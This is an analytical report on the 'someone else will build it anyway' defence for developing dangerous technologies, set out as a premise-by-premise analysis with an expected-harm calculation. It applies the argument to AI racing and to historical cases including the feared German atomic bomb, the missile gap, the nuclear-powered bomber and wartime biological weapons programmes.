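# The "someone else will build it anyway" argument for pursuing dangerous technologies

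## What the argument says and what it assumes

According to the "someone else will build it anyway" argument, one may, or should, build a dangerous technology because otherwise someone else will. Weapons scientists, governments and companies have used this common defence for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in the twentieth century and, more recently, for artificial intelligence (AI). The people who use it usually grant that the technology is dangerous. Many also grant that the world would be better off if nobody built it, and deny only that their own refusal would stop it from being built.

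In a 1975 paper, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover described a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but adds, correctly, that somebody else will do the work if he does not. The physicists who urged Britain and the United States to develop an atomic bomb around the start of the Second World War feared that a particular rival, Germany, would have one first. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast."

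A person, a company or a state can make the argument. Politicians now speak for the state in much the same terms as companies use. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It also cites a US government commission that in 2024 recommended a programme to get to advanced AI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the atomic bomb.

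This report uses some terms from the AI debate. Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Definitions of AGI vary slightly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require it to equal the best humans in every cognitive domain, while their definition with Rendall a year later covers only most cognitive tasks.

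Racing means speeding up development, at some loss of safety, mainly to finish before a rival. A company or a state can build a technology without racing, by working at whatever pace it thinks safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a state committed to racing prioritizes avoiding any rule that would slow its own developers and trying to slow its competitors. A good reason to build a technology is not enough to justify doing either of these.

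### The counterfactual, for a person, a company and a state

The argument depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the builder had abstained. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, illustrates the idea with a charity worker, Sophie, who saves ten lives a week. Jobs like hers attract many applicants, so if she turned hers down, the charity would hire someone else, perhaps slightly less efficient, who would save nine. Sophie therefore saves one more life a week than would have been saved without her. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm. An engineer at a petrochemical company makes other people worse off only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her in the job than with her replacement.

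The subtraction looks different for a state. Only one person can hold Sophie's post, so her choice determines who does the work but barely changes how much is done. A state that starts a weapons programme leaves its rival free to start one too, and if the rival does, the world has two programmes instead of one. Much of the intuitive appeal of "someone else will do it" comes from the job case, and extending it to an arms programme requires further argument.

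Amodei's essay names as rivals both other companies and the authoritarian countries that "would simply keep going" if every company in the democracies stopped. One company stopping is a different case from all of them stopping. If a single American company gives up, its American competitors carry on, so China is not left alone with the technology. A company that cites China as its reason for building therefore also has to argue that its own work changes how the country as a whole fares against China.

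### Three conclusions people draw

People use the argument to reach three conclusions, and they often slide from one to another.

The weapons scientist draws the most modest conclusion, that building is excused because it makes no difference. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) sets out the reasoning behind it while discussing cases in which many people's acts together do harm but no single act seems to change anything. Under consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right, an act is wrong only if it makes a difference, so none of these people seems to have acted wrongly. Kagan presents this as a problem for consequentialism, whereas the scientist wants to use it as a defence. Even if the defence works, it only removes one reason against building and gives no reason to build, so a person who accepted it could just as reasonably turn the job down.

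A bolder conclusion is that we have a duty to build the technology because someone else would do it worse. The speaker claims that it matters a great deal who builds it, since the other party would be crueller, more careless or less accountable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the idea behind Anthropic in this way, as a bet that a careful company could lower the total risk from AI below what it would be if the company did not exist. This conclusion is incompatible with the excuse that it makes no difference whether we build. Someone who offers both has to give one up, and the choice matters because anyone who claims to be the better builder invites people to check whether that is true.

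The argument can also conclude that we are forced to build the technology because we need it for our own defence, whether or not building it is good for the world. In the case of AI, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that a nation should race because racing serves its own interest from the claim that it morally should race because its victory would be much better for everyone. Two enemies can both be right that they need the weapon for their own safety, but they cannot both be right that their own victory would be better for the world.

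How far states are "forced" to race depends on what each would do if it could trust the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A state scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Racing scores higher whether the other state holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0), yet both states would do better if neither raced than if both did. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence, instead models the situation as a trust dilemma, in which states most prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe that others will.

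The trust dilemma, rather than the prisoner's dilemma, fits what people who use the argument tend to say. A government that says it must build because its rival will implies that it would hold back if the rival did. In a true prisoner's dilemma, it would build whatever the rival did.

### The five premises

The argument needs five premises to get from "someone else will build it" to "we should build it", where "we" means whoever is deciding.

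1. The rival will build the technology if we do not.
2. Our building it does not make the rival likelier to build it, faster or better equipped.
3. The outcome is better if we have the technology, or have it first.
4. That gain is larger than the harm our own programme adds.
5. No other course of action does better than building.

Each premise is a separate factual or moral claim, and evidence for one is usually not evidence for the next. Premise 1 is a forecast of what another party wants and is able to do, which spies and technical experts can help assess. They can also help with premise 2, but that premise is about cause and effect. A rival may be real and still get its best designs by stealing ours. Premise 3 is the first to involve values, because "better" has to mean better for someone. A government arguing from self-defence can mean its own citizens, while a company that claims a duty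 has to mean people in general. Premise 4 compares two quantities that both depend heavily on how the builder behaves. Premise 5 matters because a builder can satisfy the first four and still be wrong to build if a treaty was possible.

People who make the argument aloud tend to state premise 1 and leave the rest to be understood. Glover made the basic objection in 1975: that someone else will do it does not suffice to show that the total consequences of my doing it are no worse. Fuller statements have gaps too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the usual case for racing to AGI from four assumptions:

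- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
- Some other actor is racing already or is likely to.

The first and last of these belong to premise 1, since a rival can build the technology only if it is possible to build. The middle two belong to premise 3. Nothing in the list corresponds to premises 2, 4 and 5, which are the target of most of the two writers' criticism. They argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, that it adds catastrophic risks of its own, and that cooperation is a better option. They also challenge premise 3 by doubting whether AGI would confer such dominance.

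The excuse requires the scientist to show only that someone else will fill the post if he doesn't, and that his own work will do no more damage than his replacement's. The other two conclusions, that there is a duty to build or a necessity to build, require all five premises.

### A calculation

A simple calculation of expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by the chance that it happens, shows how the premises fit together. It assumes zero harm if nobody builds the technology. The values are illustrative because nobody has measured these quantities for any real technology. They are chosen to show which quantities the answer depends on.

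| Symbol | Meaning | Premise | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | chance that the rival builds it if we abstain | 1, which says q is high | varies |
| r | chance that the rival builds it if we build | 2, which says r is no higher than q | 0.95 |
| D | harm if the rival alone has it | 3, which says D is larger than d | 100 |
| d | harm if both have it | 3 | 60 |
| c | harm our own programme adds | 4, which says c is smaller than the gain | 20 |

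If we abstain, the expected harm is qD. If we build, we certainly incur c, and with probability r we also end up in a world where both sides have the technology, so the expected harm is c + rd. Building is better than abstaining only if

qD > c + rd.

With the values in the table, the expected loss from building is 20 + 0.95 × 60 = 77. If the rival is nearly certain to build, with q = 0.9, the expected loss from abstaining is 90, and building is the better choice. If the rival probably would not build, with q = 0.3, the expected loss from abstaining is 30, and building is much the worse choice. The break-even point is q = 0.77, so on these figures building is justified only if the builder is fairly confident that the rival will build, rather than merely thinking it more likely than not.

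That threshold is high largely because r is fixed at 0.95, so that our programme all but guarantees a rival programme. Suppose instead that our decision has no effect on the rival, so that r = q and the first part of premise 2 holds exactly. The condition becomes q(D − d) > c, or 40q > 20, and break-even falls to 0.5. Rearranging the general formula brings out the same thing. The net benefit of building equals

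q(D − d) − (r − q)d − c.

The first term is the gain from not leaving the rival alone with the technology, the second is the harm from provoking or enabling the rival, and the third is the harm from our own programme. At q = 0.9 the terms are 36, 3 and 20, for a net benefit of 13. At q = 0.3 they are 12, 39 and 20, for a net loss of 47. The second term goes from the smallest to the largest when the rival is unlikely to build the technology unless we do.

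Premise 2 also covers a rival who becomes faster or better equipped because of us, which r does not capture. One way to include this is to raise d, because a stronger rival does more harm even when we have the technology too. If the rival copied from our programme and this raised d from 60 to 75, the expected loss from building would be 91.25, and building would be the worse choice even at q = 0.9.

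The comparison so far has included only building and abstaining. A third course, perhaps an agreement under which both sides hold back and inspect each other, might have an expected loss of 25, with some allowance for cheating. It would beat both options at q = 0.9, where building has an expected loss of 77 and abstaining 90, and at q = 0.3, where the losses are 77 and 30. Premise 5 concerns whether such a course exists. Defenders of the argument reply that none does, and for AI, Amodei's January essay gave the reason that there is no meaningful way to enforce a halt on authoritarian states. But the third course need not be a halt. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted companies to keep building but more slowly, with governments coordinating the pace.

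High stakes, which people who favour building often stress, strengthen the case for it only if they raise D and leave d and c unchanged. If all three grow tenfold, the harm from building is 770 and the harm from abstaining is 1,000q, so the break-even value of q is still 0.77. If only D grows tenfold, to 1,000, the break-even value drops to about 0.08. *The Manhattan Trap* gives a reason to doubt that superintelligence would raise D alone. If a system is strong enough to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces, its own makers could not survive losing control of it, so whatever raises D also raises c.

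The calculation also fits the weapons scientist, with one change. If he takes the job, the other candidate does not, so r is zero and the condition becomes qD > c, where D is the harm the replacement would do and c is the harm he does himself. If a replacement is certain to step in and do identical work, the two sides are equal, which is what "it makes no difference" means. If there is a one in ten chance that the post will stay empty if he refuses, taking it is slightly worse than refusing.

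The simplest way to account for benefits is to subtract them from c. They matter a good deal for AI, whose builders expect cures and economic growth. If the benefits are large enough, c becomes negative, and building would be worthwhile even without a rival. The argument that someone else will build it anyway is then unnecessary, so it matters most to people who think c is positive, as Glover's scientist does.

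The formula also leaves out moral rules that forbid taking part in certain kinds of work regardless of the results. A person who accepts such a rule can agree with every number above and still refuse to do the work.

In practice the builder has to guess q, and the guess can be too high or too low. Someone who believes that q is 0.9 when it is really 0.3 will build, for a loss of 77. Abstaining would have meant a loss of 30, so the mistake adds 47. Abstaining in the belief that q is 0.3 when it is really 0.9 adds 13. If D is 200, wrongly abstaining becomes the worse mistake, adding 103 compared with 17 for wrongly building. Much therefore depends on how well the builder knows what the rival's laboratories are doing.

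## The feared German atomic bomb

The physicists who pressed for the first atomic bomb believed premise 1, that Germany would build the weapon if they did not, but they knew almost nothing about the work in German laboratories. The premise was false. They had good reasons to believe it in 1939 and much weaker ones by the end of 1944.

### Why the fear was reasonable in 1939

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, bombarded uranium with slow neutrons and found they had produced barium, a much lighter element. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled Nazi Germany for Sweden, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the uranium nucleus had split. If each split released more neutrons, those could split further nuclei in a chain reaction. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein noted in The New York Review of Books in 1992 that any nuclear physicist who read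 the work could see that fission might release a huge explosive force.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield (2022) draws on Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, to explain why Szilard then pushed for a bomb project. Szilard believed, earlier than others, that they were racing Hitler. German scientists had split the nucleus first, and there seemed no reason Germany could not stay ahead. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist then working in Liverpool, had much the same worry, though it had not occurred to him that he would put the idea into practice himself. "My fear was that someone would put the idea into practice," he wrote in 1985, as quoted in The Independent.

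Szilard's warning reached President Roosevelt in a letter signed by Albert Einstein. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) called a chain reaction almost certain in the immediate future and a bomb conceivable, "though much less certain". He reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German government official, worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium experiments. Einstein asked for a trusted go-between for the government and the physicists, attention to the supply of uranium ore, and outside money for experiments that were then running on university budgets. These requests were much smaller than the Manhattan Project that Belfield describes the letter as calling for.

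The two facts were thin evidence, but the German army did already have an organised uranium project when Einstein's letter reached Roosevelt in mid-October 1939. By the end of April, the chemist Paul Harteck and others had told the army that fission might yield a new kind of explosive, and by August it had a research programme. One participant later recalled that when somebody at a meeting on 8 September wondered aloud whether one ought to do such a thing, the physicist Walther Bothe stood up and answered, "Gentlemen, it must be done." The army also took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin soon after the war began.

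Later reports sustained the fear. The Allies learned that Germany was accumulating heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and nobody could think of a use for it except in a uranium chain reaction. In April 1941 the émigré physicist Rudolf Ladenburg passed on a message from Berlin that many German physicists were working intensively on a uranium bomb under Werner Heisenberg, that Heisenberg was delaying the work as much as he could, and that the United States should hurry (reproduced in Walker 2005, *Eine Waffenschmiede?*). The message was misleading, because the group's main effort was going into a reactor, a device that releases fission energy in a controlled way, and Walker finds that Heisenberg never delayed the work.

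### What Germany did

Heisenberg was probably the leading theoretical physicist left in Germany. In the winter of 1939–40 he worked out how a reactor could run. He also reported that nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, would make an explosive far stronger than any known. In July 1940 Weizsäcker suggested a second route to a bomb, in which a running reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that chemists could separate out and use as an explosive. This idea led towards plutonium. The Germans thus had an outline of both routes the Americans later took.

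They did not turn either one into a weapons programme. As long as Germany seemed to be winning quickly, its leaders did not need a new weapon. On 5 December 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled, the army's weapons office called in the directors of the uranium institutes and asked them for the first time when nuclear weapons might be ready. The office concluded that neither side could win the war with them, and in 1942 it handed the project to a civilian body, the Reich Research Council. Belfield dates the German decision to June 1942 and attributes it to Hitler, but Walker's documents show that the army made it earlier.

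At the meeting on 4 June, Heisenberg spoke to Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who was looking for new weapons. Heisenberg said it was not out of the question that a reactor might one day yield explosives a million times as powerful as existing ones. *Heimlich aufgezeichnete Unterhaltungen deutscher Kernphysiker auf Farm Hall*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives the physicists' estimate for a bomb as at least three to five years with the resources they had. Speer kept supporting the reactor research but backed the V-2 rocket as the large weapons project.

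Heisenberg made a version of the "someone else" argument to Speer. He said that many of the best American laboratories were working on the problem, so Germany could hardly risk dropping it. He was right about the Americans, but German officials thought a bomb could not arrive in time, so the state did not try to build one. A rival's programme gives a state a motive, but premise 1 also requires the state to believe that it can finish the work while the weapon is still useful.

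*How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, by Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), compares the scale of the German and American nuclear projects. Germany spent about 10 million marks during the war, and the United States spent 2 billion dollars. At the 1940 exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar, the American sum was 500 times as large. Popp, de Klerk and Reed estimate that a billion marks burdened the German economy about as much as a billion dollars burdened the American one, which would make the ratio 200. About a hundred scientists took part in the German project, not counting forced labourers, who included some 2,000 women from the Sachsenhausen concentration camp whom one company used in making uranium plates. The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, and the historian Alex Wellerstein estimates that it employed 485,000 people in all.

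Popp and colleagues use the American record to work out what a German bomb programme would have needed. Germany could not have separated enough uranium-235, since that part of the work alone took two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's money and labour. A few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944, but only if Germany had begun a coordinated, aggressive programme by about the middle of 1940, and even then the odds would have been poor. In their view, the German bomb programme was "never started", so it cannot be said to have failed.

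### What the Allies could find out

There were signs well before the end of the war that Germany was not building a bomb. In Britain, the physicist Rudolf Peierls followed German scientific journals and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. He and Klaus Fuchs surveyed about six months of German papers in August 1942 and found little to alarm them. German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by people a bomb project would almost certainly have needed. *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, a conference talk, also recounts a thinly documented claim that the spy Paul Rosbaud told British intelligence that Germany had given up.

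Such clues were hard to act on. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, considered a German paper on the decay of uranium. Taken at face value, it suggested that the Germans were far behind, but he warned that they might have published it to deceive. Fuchs had raised the same possibility about another paper. Popp and colleagues grant that no prudent intelligence officer would have treated the open literature as proof. This difficulty applies to premise 1 in general, because a frightened builder readily accepts signs of a rival programme and can explain away evidence against one.

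To get better evidence, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, created the Alsos mission in the autumn of 1943. This small unit of scientists and soldiers followed the Allied armies through Europe to find out how far Germany had got. Its chief scientist was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who knew many of the Germans personally. According to HistoryNet, the search led to the university in Strasbourg, where the Nazis had installed several leading scientists. Alsos reached the city in November 1944. The captured scientists would not talk, but Goudsmit found a large collection of papers. By the end of that month, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, he had concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. The capture of the remaining laboratories and scientists in 1945 confirmed his conclusion.

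Belfield's first lesson from this case and the "missile gap" of the late 1950s is that knowing whether you are really in a race is very valuable. Alsos cost almost nothing compared with the 2-billion-dollar Manhattan Project, but it could not have started work in Europe much earlier because Allied troops had to take the territory first. The Americans could have read the German journals systematically without troops, but Popp and colleagues think they probably never did.

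### Did the German physicists fail or hold back?

In the summer of 1945 the British interned ten German scientists, including Heisenberg, Hahn and Weizsäcker, at a country house called Farm Hall and recorded them through hidden microphones. On 6 August they learned that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. When Hahn asked him that night how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, he admitted, "quite honestly I have never worked it out". He estimated about a ton, which Bernstein calculates was some forty times too much. Heisenberg did not yet understand how to calculate the critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction, but a week later he gave his colleagues a far better answer.

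Frisch and Peierls, by then both in Britain, had done that calculation in the spring of 1940. Their figure of 600 grams was much too low, but it persuaded British and then American scientists that a bomb was feasible. Popp and colleagues think the main obstacle in Germany was the lack of an equivalent calculation, which left the authorities in Berlin with no basis for committing large resources.

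Weizsäcker proposed a more flattering explanation on the evening of the news. He said the physicists had not built a bomb because on principle they had not wanted to. Hahn replied that he did not believe it. The young physicist Erich Bagge told a colleague that the claim was absurd, and that it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of all of them. Heisenberg was less clear. He said he had been glad, at the bottom of his heart, to be working on a reactor, but also that in 1942 the group would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 workers. In a later interview, excerpted on the website of Stadt Haigerloch, the town where his group ran its last reactor experiment, he said that an order to build bomb factories would have been the last thing they wanted.

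Historians still disagree about Heisenberg's role. Thomas Powers has argued that he deliberately denied Hitler the bomb, and Paul Lawrence Rose that he sympathised with the regime and lacked the competence to build one. Mark Walker takes neither view. He finds no sabotage in the record, but finds that Heisenberg did not push for weapons as hard as he could have. In a later book, *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker attributes much of the confusion on the tapes to a lack of information and a desperate wish not to have been outdone. Reed (2025), reviewing the book, objects that Walker underrates how far ahead British and American understanding of bomb physics was by 1942. The claim that the German scientists refused on principle is the weakest of these accounts, because the prisoners put it together after Hiroshima, when they had strong reason to want it believed, and some of them rejected it immediately.

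How predictable the German failure was depends on which explanation is right. If Germany lacked a bomb only because it was short of money, labour and time, an outsider with good economic intelligence could have predicted the failure. If it also lacked one because nobody there did a calculation that had taken Frisch and Peierls a few days, the outcome in early 1940 depended partly on luck, and no outsider could have counted on Germany failing. By 1942 the shortages alone were probably enough to prevent a German bomb. The fear was therefore easiest to justify in the first year of the war.

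### Why the work went on

Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project so that Hitler would not be alone in having the bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, he recalls a dinner at Los Alamos in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and thousands of its soldiers were dying every day on the Eastern Front. Rotblat had also begun to think that the Germans would not be first, because the Americans were taking so long even with all their resources. He stayed for a time in case the Germans found a shortcut, he explains in a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, a biographical study. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned the bomb. He asked to leave, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain.

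Rotblat later asked why so few other scientists had left the project, since many of them had also joined because of Germany. The most common reason they gave was scientific curiosity about whether the theory worked. Others thought that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat writes that these three groups were a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let other people decide how their work would be used. None of the reasons he lists concerns a rival building the bomb first.

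Secrecy made it harder for anyone to follow Rotblat out of the project. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier accusing him of spying, conceded that it was worthless, and still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. The agreed explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Physicists who had joined because they feared a German bomb therefore lost a chance to hear a colleague say that this reason no longer applied.

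The programme had also become hard to stop. By July 1944 the construction camp at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, held 45,000 people. The first large reactor there started up in late September, about two months before Goudsmit reached his conclusion. Popp and colleagues write that by 1944 the project had become so costly and complex that stopping it was out of the question. Past spending is no reason to continue, but with the plants built, the remaining cost of a bomb was small, so even a modest benefit could seem to justify finishing it.

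Wellerstein, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, says the project gradually shifted from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon, and its target from Germany to Japan. He attributes Szilard's later opposition to this shift in goals rather than to a change of heart. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 other scientists petitioned the government to use the bomb only if Japan had first refused to surrender, and reminded it that the original purpose had been defence against the Nazis. The petition had no effect.

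### Starting and continuing

Belfield calls the race with Germany a mistake whose main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. The figure of a decade is a guess, but Walker supports the main claim. He argues that without the German project and credible reports of it, there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 and no nuclear arms race immediately afterwards.

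In their defence, the people who acted in 1939 had to decide on what they knew then. Even a small chance of a Nazi monopoly on the bomb meant a very large expected harm. In the earlier calculation, a tenfold rise in the harm of that monopoly, with nothing else changed, made building the better choice even at a one-in-ten chance of a rival bomb. A physicist in 1939 could reasonably have thought a German bomb at least that likely, because fission had been discovered in Germany, the country had excellent physicists, and its army was interested. The finding that a German programme begun by mid-1940 had some slight chance of success supports this. Rotblat wrote forty years later that he could not guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

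The defence is stronger still because the first step was cheap. Einstein had asked for a liaison officer and some research money. The large commitment came after Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941, and the Manhattan Project formally began in August 1942. Reed points out that in those months the Germans decided a bomb would be too difficult to make during the war, while the Allies decided that one could be decisive if the war went on long enough. The Allies didn't know about the German decision, and their own growing confidence that a bomb was possible made it natural to suppose that Heisenberg had reached the same view. Expanding the programme was a reasonable bet, but a weaker one than paying for research in 1939, because it cost far more and the little evidence in German journals was reassuring.

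Continuing after November 1944 needed a different justification. If the rival is not going to build the bomb, the chance q in the earlier formula is zero, and the net benefit of building becomes −rd − c. This is negative however large D is, so the harm of a Nazi monopoly, which was the whole case for building in 1939, no longer justifies the project. Because Goudsmit could have missed something, q remained slightly above zero until Germany surrendered in May 1945. The surrender eliminated the German rival two months before the first test.

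Those who wanted to finish the bomb could still appeal to Japan or the Soviet Union. The hope of ending the war with Japan quickly was a reason to have the bomb whether or not anyone else was building one, so it has to be judged on its own merits. The Soviet Union was another possible rival, but using it to justify the bomb required a new forecast of what the Soviets would do if the Americans stopped, which the evidence about Germany could not provide. Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, argues that once the project's leaders knew they had no rival, they should have asked "then what?", since an American bomb was bound to make other countries want one.

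Belfield reports that Einstein came to describe his part in this as the greatest mistake of his life. He also quotes Szilard telling the physicist Enrico Fermi, after the first chain reaction in December 1942, that the day would go down as a black one in human history. Szilard still feared a German bomb when he said this, and he went on working, so the remark is not evidence that he regretted starting. Einstein expressed his regret knowing things that nobody knew in August 1939. But his letter included no proposal for finding out how far Germany had got, or for stopping if the Germans turned out not to be building a bomb, and he could have included both at the time.

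## Other feared rivals, absent and real

Premise 1 was false of the German bomb, but a forecast can also be only partly wrong. In two American cases from the 1950s, the Soviet Union had a programme, but it was much smaller or slower than the Americans thought. In a third case, the biological weapons programmes of the Second World War, Britain and the United States worried mostly about Germany while Japan was developing the weapons.

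### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later a panel of outside experts gave President Eisenhower the Security Resources Panel's *Report to the President* (1957), better known as the *Gaither Report*. They wrote that the Soviets had "probably surpassed us in ICBM development". They warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy almost all of America's bombers on the ground, leaving the country unable to retaliate. They wanted to increase the first American ICBM force from a planned 80 missiles to 600.

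Intelligence analysts were just as alarmed. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), their highest estimate came in December 1957, when they wrote that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. They lowered this over the next two years, but the agencies disagreed about how far. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records each agency's forecasts from 1960. The last row of the table gives the September 1961 estimate that replaced them.

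| Forecaster | ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | ICBMs on launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| Revised estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The revision came after American photographic satellites began working in mid-1960 and greatly improved coverage of Soviet territory. The agencies explained it in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department later published. They concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and go on to develop a better one. The Air Force disagreed and estimated that there were about 50 launchers.

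Even an estimate of 10 Soviet ICBMs was probably too high. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* quotes Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked largely for the Air Force. Ellsberg recalls learning that the Soviets had exactly four ICBMs, all at one site, against about forty American ones. Belfield dates the discovery to June 1961, but the agencies did not revise their June estimate until September.

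Ellsberg had worked seventy-hour weeks at RAND to prevent a Soviet surprise attack. In his late twenties, he had not joined the institute's generous pension plan because he did not expect to live to collect it. The new figure invalidated nearly all the secret studies he had read or worked on. In his words, it also "virtually demolished" the premise that the Soviets were pursuing world conquest as Hitler had, since they had passed up their one chance to build a force that could disarm the United States. The evidence does not fully support that last inference. The Soviets had not raced to deploy their first missile, but that could have been because it was clumsy, and it is weak evidence of what they would do with a better one. By about 1970 they had more ICBMs than the United States.

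Belfield thinks the scare brought the development and stockpiling of ICBMs forward by around five years. The scare probably affected the number of missiles more than the date of the first ones, because the Gaither panel was adding to an existing American programme. According to the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), a congressional reprint of the panel's report, Eisenhower did not take up most of its advice. The larger expansion came under Kennedy, who had campaigned partly on the missile gap. In March 1961, six months before the correction, he asked Congress for ten more missile submarines and double the production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM. He called this an "insurance philosophy" and admitted the extra capacity might never be needed. The correction did not reverse the expansion, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000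 Minuteman missiles.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

From 1946 the United States tried to build a bomber that a nuclear reactor could keep in the air for days. The main difficulty was weight, because a shield thick enough to protect the crew from the reactor made the aircraft too heavy to be useful. Between 1955 and 1957 the Air Force flew a converted bomber with a working reactor on board, but the reactor did not drive the engines. The crew sat in a lead and rubber compartment that weighed nearly 12 tons, as Smithsonian magazine's *The World Wasn’t Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025) recounts.

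On 1 December 1958 the trade journal Aviation Week announced that the Soviets were already flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber. It printed dimensions and sketches, and its editor blamed American leaders for timidity and penny-pinching. Nine days later Eisenhower (1958), in *The President's News Conference*, said there was "no reliable evidence of any kind" that such an aircraft had flown. The editor later argued that the United States was falling behind whether or not the bomber had flown on nuclear power.

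Garthoff (2016), a former CIA analyst, compared the story with the secret estimates of the time and concluded that advocates of the American programme had made most of it up to win support. The bomber in the sketches was real but had ordinary engines, and it did not fly until October 1959. In the retrospective *1958*, Aviation Week's editors call the report the product of an "elaborate hoax" and accept that it helped keep American research funded for a few more years.

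The Soviets did have a programme, although American intelligence had almost no evidence of it. Garthoff reports that it was a low priority until 1955. In the summer of 1961 the Soviets flew a bomber carrying a reactor that, like the American one, provided no thrust. They ran into the same shielding problem as the Americans and cancelled the work that year. At the time of the Aviation Week story they were therefore several years behind the Americans, who were still far from a usable aircraft.

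Kennedy ended the American programme in March 1961, saying that it would need another billion dollars just to reach a first experimental flight. The *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* by the GAO, Congress's auditor, put the amount already spent at $1,040 million. Brookings' *Converted B-36 bomber (NB-36H)* gives a figure of more than $7 billion, apparently in 1990s dollars. No aircraft had flown on nuclear power, and nobody had built a prototype.

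Fear of the Soviets was only one reason the programme lasted so long. It began before anyone suspected a Soviet rival, and the Air Force wanted bombers that could stay aloft, out of reach of a surprise attack. But the rivalry helped it survive in 1958. According to Garthoff, the National Security Council initially decided that year to cancel the programme, and its supporters in the Air Force, Congress and the Atomic Energy Commission used the alarm after Sputnik to block the decision.

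### Biological weapons in the Second World War

Britain set up a biological weapons group at Porton Down, its chemical warfare station, in 1940, and the United States began its own programme in 1942. Both wanted to be able to defend themselves and to retaliate, at first mainly against Germany. They had some reason to fear Germany, since its agents had infected horses and mules bound for the Allies in the First World War and its bacteriology was excellent.

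The Allied biological weapons programmes grew large. British scientists exploded anthrax bombs among sheep on Gruinard, a Scottish island that stayed contaminated for more than forty years. Britain also made five million cattle cakes laced with anthrax to drop on German farmland. The American programme employed about 4,000 people at its peak. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies prepared more than a million doses of vaccine against botulinum toxin in case German rockets carried it.

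Germany had very little to match this. Hitler forbade preparations for offensive biological warfare in 1942, though he allowed defensive research. A few officials tried to get around the order, but none produced a usable weapon. German officers worried about an Allied biological attack.

Japan had been working on biological weapons since the early 1930s. Unit 731, led by the army doctor Shiro Ishii, killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments in occupied Manchuria. Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on the Chinese cities of Ningbo in 1940 and Changde in 1941. Chinese officials reported the attacks to the Allies, whose experts found the evidence inconclusive.

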